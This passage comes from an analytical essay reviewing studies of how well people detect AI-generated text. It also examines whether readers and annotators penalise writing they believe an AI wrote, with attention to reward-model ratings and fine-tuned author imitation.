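Read also expects tastes to change. If people want to prefer human writing, they will value whatever they currently take to be a sign of it, including faults. He points out that em dashes and "not X but Y" sentences passed for good prose a few years ago but are now mocked on social media, and he wonders how soon people will prefer run-on sentences. If models learn to write less smoothly, he thinks readers will change their preferences again to stay ahead of them.

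None of the poetry or story experiments can test this, because their readers' rules of thumb identified AI text no better than chance, or slightly worse. A test would need readers who are usually right, such as people trained to detect AI text. Even then, readers might prefer clumsy prose because they are tired of smooth writing, which would be feature dislike, rather than because they want to side with human authors.

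### Accusations in book reviews

In experiments, researchers ask participants about AI, which may prompt them to suspect it, whereas book reviewers raise the subject themselves. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. A second model rescored a fifth of the reviews, and Dibia scored 50 by hand.

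Only 38 of these reviews, or 4.4%, scored high enough for Dibia to count them as accusations. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that is just 13 reviews of three titles. No other category exceeded 6%. Gardening came second, partly because reviewers had found pictures that looked AI-generated and authors who did not seem to exist.

Many accusations rested on weaker evidence. Of the 36 that Dibia could classify by their main evidence, seven had none, seven were based mainly on shallow content and eight on prose style. One reviewer of *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI, mentioned its em dashes and "three point sentences". Reviewers who alleged AI use complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than other dissatisfied reviewers did, and less about matters such as misleading titles.

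Dibia distinguishes accusations with concrete evidence, such as a vanished author, from what he calls *ambient* suspicion, in which "AI-generated" has become a general complaint about formulaic writing. Two readers made this complaint about books published in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. In 2024, one described most of a book as "AI generated", and in 2025 the other said that a different book "read like copied from ChatGPT". Six accusations were also about study guides for computer security exams, which follow a published list of topics and would be formulaic whoever wrote them.

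A reviewer who calls a 2018 book AI-generated may have disliked the prose and used the term as an insult, in which case the low rating led to the accusation. The reviewer may also have sincerely suspected AI and liked the book less because of it. The review looks the same in both cases, although Dibia leans towards the view that such reviewers are describing quality rather than detecting AI.

These reviews can't show how often suspicion lowers a rating, because Dibia looked for it only in critical reviews, which leaves out any reader who suspected AI and still gave the book five stars. There is no sign that the accusations hurt sales. Books with at least one accusation had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for books without any, a difference that could easily be chance. The most frequently accused title still averaged 4.1 stars.

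In human evaluations, annotators often have to explain their choices, and an explanation such as "sounds like AI" could refer to a belief about the source or to repetitive sentences and thin content. A developer who counts all such comments as evidence of a source penalty will overestimate the penalty, while treating them all as remarks about quality will miss it.

### Research abstracts from before ChatGPT

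*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied readers with more expertise. The 69 participants knew machine learning, and most had or were pursuing a doctorate. They evaluated abstracts of machine learning papers. Some abstracts were the originals, from between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, had edited some of the others and written the rest from the full papers. About half the readers were told which kind they were reading, and the rest had to guess.

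Those who guessed did no better than chance. Their answers show how readily they suspected human authors:

| Real source of the abstract | Guessed human | Guessed human with AI editing | Guessed AI | Share who suspected some use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 15 | 3 | 56% |
| Human with AI editing | 11 | 18 | 4 | 67% |
| AI | 20 | 10 | 3 | 39% |

Readers suspected some use of AI in 18 of the 32 human abstracts and 13 of the 33 that a model had written from scratch. When they rated the likelihood of AI involvement from 0 to 4, human abstracts averaged 1.63 and fully AI-generated ones 1.30. These averages are below the scale's midpoint of 2 and indicate mild suspicion at most, although Akpinar and colleagues describe them as above the neutral midpoint. The differences between the kinds of abstract were not significant.

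Readers often gave mistaken reasons for taking human abstracts as AI-generated and AI-generated ones as human. One thought a language model had written the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human abstract. Another first thought that a non-native English speaker had written a human abstract, then decided from its structure that a model had. A third praised an AI-generated abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher who understood the problem. Some readers seem to have taken unclear English as a sign of AI and fluent English as a sign of a human author. This is close to the pattern in the poetry studies, but the reverse of what one would expect given that models write fluently.

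Readers trusted both human-written and model-edited abstracts more when they knew the source. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the human-written abstracts was 0.38 among readers who had to guess the source and 0.78 among those who knew it. For the model-edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. Readers who had to guess may have trusted the abstracts less because they suspected more AI involvement than there was.

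Akpinar and colleagues say that disclosure raised trust even in fully AI-generated abstracts, but their figures hardly support this. Trust in these abstracts was 0.51 among readers who guessed and 0.54 among readers who knew. Only the second figure differed significantly from zero, which does not mean that the two differed from each other. Disclosure appears to have raised trust in abstracts that people had written, with or without AI editing, and to have made almost no difference to fully AI-generated ones.

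The readers who had to guess are an imperfect baseline, like Zhu and colleagues' workers who saw no labels, because the researchers' questions about AI may have made them wary. A third group that heard nothing about AI would have shown whether trust falls when a source is undisclosed or when somebody draws attention to the source.

### Penalties on text that people wrote

Human-written texts that readers suspect of being AI-generated are especially informative, because faults introduced by a model cannot explain any low ratings they receive. When a rater suspects an AI-generated answer and marks it down, the answer may really contain faults that models tend to produce, such as an invented source, and both the suspicion and the low rating would then be reasonable. If a person wrote the answer, the remaining explanations are a source penalty, feature dislike, cue inference, a demand response,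 or an ordinary human weakness that the rater attributed to AI.

Mistaking human writing for AI text is not rare. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, raters gave 30 verdicts on texts that people had written unaided. They attributed the text to AI in 13 verdicts and to a mixture of human and AI work in 12. Thirty verdicts are too few for a reliable rate, and another group of readers might do much better.

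People had written every profile in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, so real differences between human and AI writing could not explain why participants distrusted the profiles they suspected were AI-generated. But a badly written profile could have caused both the suspicion and the distrust, so the evidence that belief matters has to come from the labels, which the researchers controlled.

Wrongful suspicion can also do harm that doesn't show up in an average. If raters suspect human and AI-generated answers equally often, the bracket in the formula above is zero and the comparison between the two is correct, but individual answers still lose points unfairly. The loss would fall mainly on people whose usual style resembles a model's, including those who write formally or have long used em dashes. A developer who trains a reward model on these ratings would teach it to mark down that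 style, whoever used it.

Proof that a person wrote a text should raise its ratings if readers had marked it down because they thought AI wrote it, but not if they disliked the writing itself. The two old books suggest that a publication date could easily provide this proof. Researchers could show some readers a passage from 2018 with its publication date before they rate it, and show others the same passage without the date.

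## Readers who have learned to tell: a feedback experiment and expert annotators

To test Read's forecast, researchers need readers who can usually tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They can train readers to do this or hire people who already can. Training gives better evidence if researchers choose at random who receives it, because people who taught themselves to recognise AI-generated text may also differ from other readers in taste or education.

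### Seventeen pairs, with and without the answers

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in Czech, reported in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of texts ranging from fiction to blogs and transcribed speech, and had it continue each one in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of the model's continuation with about 100 words of the real one, which produced 672 pairs. They also removed formatting characters and made the quotation marks uniform so that formatting could not reveal the source.

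The 254 readers were native speakers with an average age of 24, most of them from a university's volunteer pool. Each read 17 randomly chosen pairs of texts, plus three pairs that served as attention checks. For every pair, readers said which text was easier to read, then which one a person had written and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. They were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The feedback group saw the true source of both texts after each answer, while the other group learned their results only at the end.

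Readers with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for readers without it. In the researchers' statistical model, each further pair multiplied the feedback group's odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, while the other group did not improve. At that rate, a reader starting at 55% would reach about 74% by the seventeenth pair. The actual learning curve was much less smooth, but the feedback group stayed ahead throughout the second half.

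The feedback gave readers the answers without explanations, so they had to work out for themselves what texts of each kind had in common. Much of their learning seems to have consisted of dropping mistaken assumptions about AI text. Readers without feedback tended to associate AI with static, formal and tightly connected prose, like that of an administrative document. They did well when GPT-4o's text fitted this idea and badly when it didn't. In the feedback group, these features made little difference to accuracy.

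A few readers without feedback were consistently wrong, which suggests that they could tell the two kinds of text apart but mistook the AI text for human and the human text for AI. No one in the feedback group stayed consistently wrong. The two groups were about equally confident on average, but readers without feedback did worse than chance when they felt most certain. Annotators rarely find out who wrote the texts they have rated, so their position is closer to that of the readers without feedback.

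### The text that reads more easily

The experiment is relevant to ratings because readers in both groups judged which text in each pair was easier to read. They chose the human text in only about 30% of pairs, and the groups did not differ significantly. Readers also tended to think that a person had written the easier text, which misled them because GPT-4o's text was usually easier.

Feedback weakened that belief. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when a reader found the human text easier as when they found the AI text easier. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. These figures come from separate models, but a rough comparison of the two suggests that the difference is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02). Combining them with the overall accuracy, and assuming that exactly 30% of readers' choices favoured the human text in each group, gives an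 approximate picture of what changed:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the author when the human text seemed easier | 85% | 82% |
| Right about the author when the AI text seemed easier | 43% | 58% |
| Thought a person had written the easier text | 66% | 54% |

Feedback changed readers' beliefs about whether humans or AI write more smoothly, but they still found the same texts smooth. If learning to recognise AI-generated text made people rate it lower, these readers should have chosen GPT-4o's text as the easier one to read less often than the group without feedback did, and they did not. Random assignment rules out systematic differences between the two groups as an explanation. This is some evidence that people can get better at recognising AI-generated text without changing how they judge the text itself.

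Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a belief about the author can affect even an impression as basic as ease of reading. Their workers also chose the more readable of two texts, and swapping the author labels moved their choices by 33.2 percentage points.

A better objection is that the training changed readers' beliefs too little. Swapping correct labels for false ones takes readers from always being right about the author to always being wrong, if they believe the labels. Feedback only raised accuracy from 55.4% to 65.1%, about a tenth of that distance. If beliefs that readers form themselves have as much influence as labels, the expected shift in the Czech experiment is

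$$33.2 \times (0.651 - 0.554) \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Each group made roughly 2,160 choices. If all of these were independent, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about ±2.7 points. The actual margin is wider because each reader made 17 choices. An effect as strong as the one Zhu and colleagues found could therefore have gone unnoticed. The order of the questions may also have reduced the effect, since some readers probably judged ease of reading before they thought about the author. After the first pair, though, everyone knew that the second question was coming.

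Readability also differs from preference. A reader may find a text easy to read but bland. In the Czech poetry study, readers much preferred the stanzas they took for human. Milička and colleagues did not ask which text their readers liked better. Someone who learns that smooth prose usually comes from a model could start to like it less without finding it any harder to read.

Both the training and the texts were short. A 100-word passage may contain one group of three parallel items, while a full document by a model might contain seven. Reading seventeen passages from different genres can teach someone to recognise a sign of AI writing, but is unlikely to make them tired of it. The experiment therefore tests the source penalty, which depends only on who readers believe wrote the text, better than it tests feature dislike, which probably grows over months of repetition.

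### Editors who were nearly always right

Some people recognise AI-generated text far more reliably than the Czech readers did. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired freelancers to read American magazine and newspaper articles of up to about 1,000 words. Each batch contained 30 articles written by people and 30 that a model had written from the same titles and subtitles. The annotators read the articles one at a time in random order, without knowing that they came in pairs. They decided whether a person or AI had written each article and explained each decision in a paragraph.

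Four of the first five annotators rarely or never used language models for writing. They recognised 56.7% of the AI-generated articles but attributed about 52% of the human ones to AI, so they could hardly tell the difference. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The fifth annotator edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth annotator's, mostly editors, proofreaders and writers. On average, the fifth annotator and the four recruits recognised 92.7% of the AI-generated articles in the first batch and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI.

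Values beyond 0.2 on Bang's blinding index indicate that blinding has failed. The experts' guesses score about 0.85 for the AI-generated articles and 0.93 for the human ones, while the four non-experts' guesses score 0.13 and about −0.03. If a developer gave these articles to both groups without labels, the evaluation would be blind only for the non-experts.

The experts judged four further batches, bringing the total to 300 articles. The AI-generated articles in these batches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, from OpenAI's o1-pro, and from o1-pro with instructions to avoid the signs the experts had said they looked for. The majority vote of the five experts was right for 299 articles, while their individual overall accuracies ranged from about 79% to 96%. One expert took informal language as a sign of a human author, and recognised only five of the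 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones. Another relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. In the batch with Claude's articles, the rate at which this expert wrongly labelled human-written articles as AI-generated rose from zero to 30%.

Russell and colleagues had a model sort the experts' explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned. An explanation could mention several.

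| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts looked for in AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only ... but also", lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Flawless grammar, few dashes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, predictable writing without humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike |
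| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explanation and irrelevant detail |

Several of these clues are matters of style that have little to do with quality, but others are faults in their own right. A reader bored by a predictable article has reason to rate it lower whoever wrote it, and the boredom may also make the reader suspect AI.

The entry on punctuation is surprising, because the em dash has a reputation as a sign of AI writing. These experts thought that AI avoided dashes, and one took dashes and brackets as signs that a person had written an article. If they still thought so when they compared the two answers about bread, a source penalty would make them reject the plain one. A source penalty can therefore push the ratings of two experienced groups in opposite directions if they have learned different rules.

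Russell and colleagues did not ask the experts how good the articles were. Some of the comments suggest that readers who recognise AI text can also feel contempt for it. One expert responded to an article's conclusion about a "beacon of hope and inspiration" with "Hello, AI." But the experts were explaining their judgements about authorship, so their comments are poor evidence of how they would rate the articles' quality.

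### Exposure, feedback and selection

Russell and colleagues' title suggests that frequent use of ChatGPT for writing makes people good at recognising its prose, but they selected their experts for accuracy, so the study doesn't show how accurate the typical frequent user is. They invited ten more people, all of whom often used models and had edited model-generated text, and tested them on five articles that most of the original annotators had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right. Those five read the full batch of 60, and four of them reached the 90% needed to count as experts. If everyone had been guessing, about two of the ten would have passed the first test, so frequent users are probably better than average. But one of the non-experts used AI every day, though not for writing.

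In the Czech experiment, frequent users of language models were no better at identifying AI-generated text than infrequent users, with or without feedback. The two findings are compatible if the kind of use matters. Editors who generate a draft and then correct it know where every sentence came from, so they get something like the feedback that Milička and colleagues gave half their readers. Students who ask a chatbot to explain a formula also know the source of the answer, but they have less reason to study how it is written and may never compare it with a person's answer.

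Earlier attempts to teach the skill mostly failed. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Clark and colleagues gave people guidelines, annotated examples or pairs of texts to compare, but accuracy on GPT-3 text rose only to about 55%. Milička and colleagues add that only the examples made a significant difference, and that feedback did not help in a 2023 study by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman. The Czech readers got more practice than Clark's participants, and seeing the true sources let them correct themselves as they went. The researchers can't say which of these differences mattered, because the studies also used different models, languages and kinds of text.

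Practice may also have limits. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but declined after about 30, as people increasingly called everything fake. Participants averaged just over two judgments each, so the later results come from the few who kept going, and they may not be typical. Still, annotators often judge hundreds of texts, and if fatigue made them suspect AI everywhere, they would no longer penalise one answer more than another for seeming AI-generated.

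Most readers have not learned to recognise AI-generated text. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, and they were right around 59% of the time. A pool of annotators could therefore contain many who recognise little AI-generated text and a few who recognise nearly all of it, in which case the average would not describe either group.

### Nineteen researchers and sixteen datasets

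*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most directly connects recognition with preference. Its 19 annotators were students and researchers in language technology, each judging text in their native language. They examined almost 8,800 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, usually a human text next to a machine-generated one. Their average accuracy at telling the two apart was 87.6%, but it ranged from about 50% for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% for some news datasets. Many of the datasets had only one annotator.

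Formatting made some of the AI-generated text easy to recognise. The Italian news stories by larger models always had the title between double asterisks, and the annotator noticed after only two or three examples. Machine-generated Arabic news came in short paragraphs, while the human articles had lost their paragraph breaks. Some of the Chinese essays began with the word "title". The Czech readers could not use such clues, because Milička and colleagues had removed the formatting. Spotting asterisks does not show that an annotator can recognise AI-generated text from its prose.

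The annotators then listed the differences they had noticed. They reported that human texts had more names, dates and figures and varied more in length and mood, while the models wrote in general terms and missed cultural detail. They used these lists to write new instructions telling the models to avoid the faults. When they judged a new set of texts from 13 of the datasets, their accuracy fell to 72.5%.

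Finally, ten annotators said whether they preferred the human text, the machine text from the original instructions, the machine text from the improved instructions, or none of them.

| Material | Annotators' accuracy in the first round | What they tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 98% to 100% | Human text, with large exceptions |
| Chinese school essays | 97% to 98% | Human text, with exceptions |
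| Russian news | 100% (one annotator) | Human text for that annotator, machine text for two others |
| Arabic summaries | 82% | Machine text |
| Russian summaries of research articles | 80% | Machine text |
| Arabic tweets | 50% | Machine text |

For the summaries and tweets, annotators preferred the machine text at least two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that when annotators can clearly identify human writing, a "social or psychological bias toward peer-authored text emerges", and that they otherwise tend to favour the machine's. This amounts to a penalty for machine text, or a bonus for human authors, that appears only when annotators recognise the source, which is what Read's forecast implies.

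### A bias towards human authors?

The figure of "at least two thirds" does not by itself show that annotators who can't identify the source prefer machine writing. Two of the three texts came from a machine, so an annotator picking at random would choose machine text two thirds of the time. Across all the material, annotators chose human text about half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Some choices were clearly not random, though. Annotators particularly favoured the improved machine text among the Russian summaries and the original machine text among the Arabic ones.

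The comparison between tweets and essays also confounds recognition with the type of text. In the formula introduced for the poetry studies, AI-generated text has a lead of $q - s(2c - 1)$, where $q$ is its lead when beliefs about the author play no part, $s$ is the penalty for suspicion and $c$ is accuracy. For tweets, $c$ is about 0.5, so the annotators' choices measure $q$. For essays, $c$ is close to 1, so the choices measure $q - s$. The difference between the two equals the penalty only if models are as good at essays as at tweets, and there is no reason to expect that.

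The annotators' notes describe large differences in quality, regardless of who wrote the text. Human summaries of Arabic articles sometimes left out key points and contained mistakes, while the machine's were more informative. In the machine-written Chinese essays, however, the annotators complained of abrupt transitions and grand phrases with little substance. Poor machine writing is also easier to recognise, so quality alone could lead annotators to prefer human text where recognition is high and machine text where it is low. For the tweets, the people and the original models had also written about different topics.

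However, a preference for machine text does not always reflect quality. The improved instructions for the Russian summaries called for results, experiments and figures, but the model had only the article's title and field, so any results it added were guesses. Annotators who liked these versions may have taken specific detail as a sign of a good summary, which is reasonable only when the writer has read the article. If so, cue inference worked in favour of the machine text.

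Annotators differed widely in their preferences. On the Zhihu questions, one chose the human answer only seven times, while another chose it 284 times (95% of cases). Everyone who had judged these answers could identify the human ones almost perfectly, so recognition cannot explain the gap. It seems to come from what they wanted in an answer. One annotator preferred sincere, uplifting replies and disliked how sarcastic and harsh Zhihu users could be. With only five Chinese annotators, replacing one could change the overall result.

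Annotators' preferences on 100 emotional questions from the same site, about matters such as divorce and depression, also count against the proposed bias. If annotators prefer human authors, that preference should be strongest on such questions. Wang and colleagues report in their main text that three of the four annotators preferred the machine's answers, but in an appendix that two did. In either case, knowing that a person had written an answer did not reliably make annotators like it.

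The Russian news comparison comes closest to a fair test, because three annotators chose between the same texts. The one who had identified every human article preferred human writing, and the two with medium accuracy preferred machine writing. With only three annotators, this difference could reflect individual taste. A careful reader might also notice more flaws in a machine-written article, and so both recognise it and like it less. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also finds that trained writers and general readers want different things from a text.

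The annotators' earlier work on the same material may also have influenced their preferences. Before anyone asked what they preferred, they had spent hours looking for the models' faults, listed them and written instructions to remove them. An annotator who has just listed "firstly, then, moreover, finally" as a mark of AI writing will notice it in the next essay and may find it more annoying than before. The study itself would then have strengthened that annotator's feature dislike. A demand response is also possible, since the annotators worked in-house on a project about the gap between human and machine writing and knew its aims.

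Some reasons for trusting human answers are hard to call biases. One Zhihu user asked how many students two local tutoring schools had placed at top universities. People who live nearby might know, but a model's answer would probably be a guess. Annotators also trusted people more for restaurant recommendations and medical suggestions. When an answer depends on having been somewhere or done something, the author's identity is evidence of whether the answer is true. A low rating for the machine's answer then reflects cue inference, which is often correct.

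### Human translations that readers could not identify

A study of novels shows that readers can prefer human writing without being able to recognise it. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, paid 15 keen readers to compare two English versions of the opening of a recent French, Polish or Japanese novel. A professional translated one version, and a chain of Claude and GPT models produced and revised the other. Each excerpt was about 8,000 words, or 30 pages. Readers finished both versions before comparing them, and a day later reread them side by side in sections of about 300 words.

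Two readers judged each of the 15 books, and 17 of their 30 guesses about which version came from AI were right. Common beliefs about AI writing, such as that em dashes reveal it or that AI doesn't swear, misled some readers. Overall, the readers still preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 comparisons, which could be chance. Section by section, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a significant majority.

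Ferstler and colleagues also found that readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. As with the Czech stanzas, readers may have liked a version first and then guessed that it was human. But belief alone can hardly explain the result of the closer reading. Readers had guessed correctly 17 times out of 30 at the first reading. If they had kept to those guesses and always chosen the version they believed was human, about 57% of the choices would have gone to the human translation. The rest of its advantage must have come from the translations themselves, and readers commented that the human versions were natural and drew them in.

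Wang and colleagues' annotators could recognise human text and also preferred it, so it was unclear whether recognition had caused the preference. Ferstler and colleagues' readers had much the same preference with very little recognition. Wang and colleagues have released their annotators' labels, so other researchers could at least compare, within that dataset, the choices annotators made on texts they identified correctly with the choices they made on texts they did not. The subject matter would then be the same, but the texts would still differ in quality, because the easiest ones to identify are often those with the most obvious faults.

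## Trained writers, general readers and fine-tuned models

One way to separate the effect of recognition on ratings from that of quality is to remove whatever lets experts recognise a model's prose, then see whether they like it better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports an experiment that comes close to this, but Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran it to find out whether AI imitations of well-known authors could compete with human writing, which matters in lawsuits over the use of books as training data. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

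### Fifty authors, imitated by people and models

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing or were studying for one. The writers chose authors to imitate from a list of 50 that included Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, and wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. They earned $75 per piece and had no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old models now, received the same instructions.

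For 30 living authors, the researchers also used fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected texts. They bought each author's books, cut them into short passages and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce each passage from a summary. They excluded the passage that the writers had to imitate from the training data.

Readers then compared a human and an AI version of the same passage, without labels. They chose either the better-written version or, when also shown the original passage, the one closer to its style. The trained readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. All of them had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. Of the 10,920 judgments, 1,440 came from the trained readers.

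### Reading the odds ratios

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a text that wins 75% of its comparisons has odds of 3. The odds ratio in this study is the odds that readers choose an AI excerpt divided by the odds that they choose a human one. Readers preferred the AI excerpts if the ratio is above 1 and the human ones if it is below 1.

These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, because every win for one excerpt is a loss for the other. If AI wins 74% of comparisons, its odds are 74/26, or about 2.8, and the human odds are 26/74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8. To get back from the odds ratio $OR$ to the share of comparisons $p$ that AI won, the formula is

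$$p = \frac{\sqrt{OR}}{1 + \sqrt{OR}}$$

By this way of counting, the 70-to-30 split in the bread example would be an odds ratio of 5.4.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | AI chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
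| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers clearly preferred human writing to AI writing when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI writing once the models were fine-tuned. This preference for fine-tuned AI was modest on quality, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02, which means they chose the AI writing about 52% to 64% of the time. When the models were only prompted, general readers already preferred the AI writing on quality and had no significant preference on style.

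Other accounts of the experiment give larger figures. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases. It counts each pair of excerpts once, by the majority vote of three trained readers, and a majority vote exaggerates any preference most individuals share.

The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the quality of prompted excerpts was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. The trained readers may have agreed because they shared standards of good prose, or because they had all learned to recognise the same stylistic signs of AI text.

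### What the detector scores can show

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether detectability explained the reversal by running every excerpt through Pangram, a commercial program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated, from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.9, Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

The researchers then tested whether an excerpt's score predicted readers' choices. When trained readers compared prompted AI with human writing, the odds that they would choose an excerpt for quality were 7.5 times as high at a score of 0 as at a score of 1. For style, they were 6.3 times as high. General readers did not avoid high-scoring excerpts, and slightly preferred them on quality.

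Finally, the researchers tested whether fine-tuning changed the link between score and choice. Among trained readers, fine-tuning shifted the estimated effect of a high score from strongly negative to mildly positive. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removes the penalty for detectable text.

This analysis mostly repeats the finding that trained readers preferred the human versions. Pangram's scores were almost all close to 0 or 1, and every comparison set one human excerpt against one AI excerpt, so for prompted text a high score indicated little more than AI authorship. On the log-odds scale, the effect of the score on quality judgments was −2.01, almost identical to the difference between AI and human authorship, −2.02.

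After fine-tuning, the problem is the opposite, because Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 AI excerpts. Trained readers also made only nine quality judgments about each excerpt, so there are too few data to show whether they still penalised detectable text. The model estimates that they would choose a fine-tuned excerpt with a score of 0.9 about 68% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 37% to 89%.

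Among the prompted models, trained readers chose Claude's excerpts for quality 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. Pangram missed at most about five of the 150 prompted excerpts, so it must have detected at least about 45 of Claude's 50. Trained readers therefore didn't always reject text that software could detect as AI-generated. They may have failed to recognise some of the Claude excerpts that Pangram detected, or they may have thought Claude wrote better than the other models.

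### How much of the effect clichés explain

The researchers also used mediation analysis, as Raj and colleagues did for authenticity, to examine which features of the text might explain the detector's effect. The method estimates how strongly the supposed cause predicts an intermediate factor, and how strongly that factor predicts the outcome when the cause is held constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, and dividing that by the total effect gives the share mediated.

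Suppose, for illustration, that the share of words in clichés is four percentage points higher in a flagged excerpt than in an unflagged one, and that each extra point lowers the log-odds of being chosen by 0.08, whatever the detector score. The indirect effect through clichés is then 4 × −0.08, or −0.32. If the total effect is −2.01, clichés account for about 16% of it.

To measure cliché density, the researchers had a Claude model list the clichés in each excerpt, then kept only those that two researchers had separately confirmed. Among trained readers, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the detector's effect on choices between human and prompted AI writing. Together with two other features, it accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for cliché density alone was 1.3%, which did not differ significantly from zero.

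The word "mediated" implies a causal chain, which is impossible here because readers never saw the detector scores and a score does not put clichés into a text. A more cautious description is that clichés make an excerpt both easier to detect and less attractive to trained readers. The study did not vary clichés independently, so their apparent effect may come partly from other weaknesses that usually accompany them. The analysis was also exploratory and left about three quarters of the effect unexplained. That remainder could include a source penalty or, equally, faults that the researchers did not measure, such as strained metaphors.

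### A penalty removed or better prose

One interpretation is that trained readers recognised the prompted excerpts as AI-generated and marked them down for it, and that fine-tuning worked by hiding the source. The writers had relevant experience, since all of them had taught undergraduates. One, who often edited school essays, later told Chakrabarty and Dhillon in an interview that they were "pretty good at identifying AI-generated essays". The writers may also have been looking for AI text. The researchers say that their affiliation with AI research deterred some writers from taking part, so those who agreed probably suspected that some of the excerpts came from a model. Another writer said "you want to always be picking the person", which would be a reason to mark down text they thought was AI-generated.

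Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon support this reading with the correlation between trained readers' judgments of style and quality, which was 0.64 for prompted text and 0.39 for fine-tuned text. They suggest that signs of "AI-ness" in the style had also been lowering the quality ratings. But a clumsy excerpt can be both a poor imitation and poor prose, which would produce the same correlation even if readers never thought about AI.

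The other reading is that fine-tuning made the writing better, and the trained readers' explanations support it. Three of them compared a human imitation of the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte with one by prompted GPT-4o, which likened idle weeks to an overcooked noodle and ended by explaining its point. All three chose the human version. They objected to the AI version's metaphors, clichés and over-explanation, and none mentioned AI. When the same human text was paired with the fine-tuned model's version, all three trained readers chose the AI version, praising its narrative voice or its humour. These explanations are not conclusive, because readers were instructed to give evidence from the text, which left little room to mention suspicions about its author.

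General readers' choices also suggest that fine-tuning did more than remove a penalty on detectable text. These readers applied no such penalty, yet GPT-4o's share of their choices on quality rose from 62% when prompted to 70% when fine-tuned, and on style from 53% to 80%. The rise could instead mean that the 30 authors chosen for fine-tuning were easier to imitate than the full 50. Among trained readers, GPT-4o's share on quality rose from 19% to 58%, which in log-odds is five times the gain among general readers. Fine-tuning could have produced the extra gain by removing a source penalty that only trained readers applied, or by removing faults that only they noticed.

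The label experiments suggest roughly how large such a penalty might be. Swapping correct author labels for false ones moves readers from penalising the AI-generated text to penalising the human one, so the penalty is about half the resulting shift. That makes it about 0.28 in log-odds in Haverals and Martin's experiment with people, and about 0.81 for the news summaries in Zhu and colleagues' study, the largest of the three effects they measured. If trained writers had recognised every excerpt by prompted GPT-4o and applied a penalty in this range, removing it would raise GPT-4o's share on quality to between 24% and 35%, still far below the 58% it reached after fine-tuning. A source penalty could explain the whole reversal only if trained writers penalise AI much more heavily than the people in those experiments did, which is possible, given the threat AI poses to their profession.

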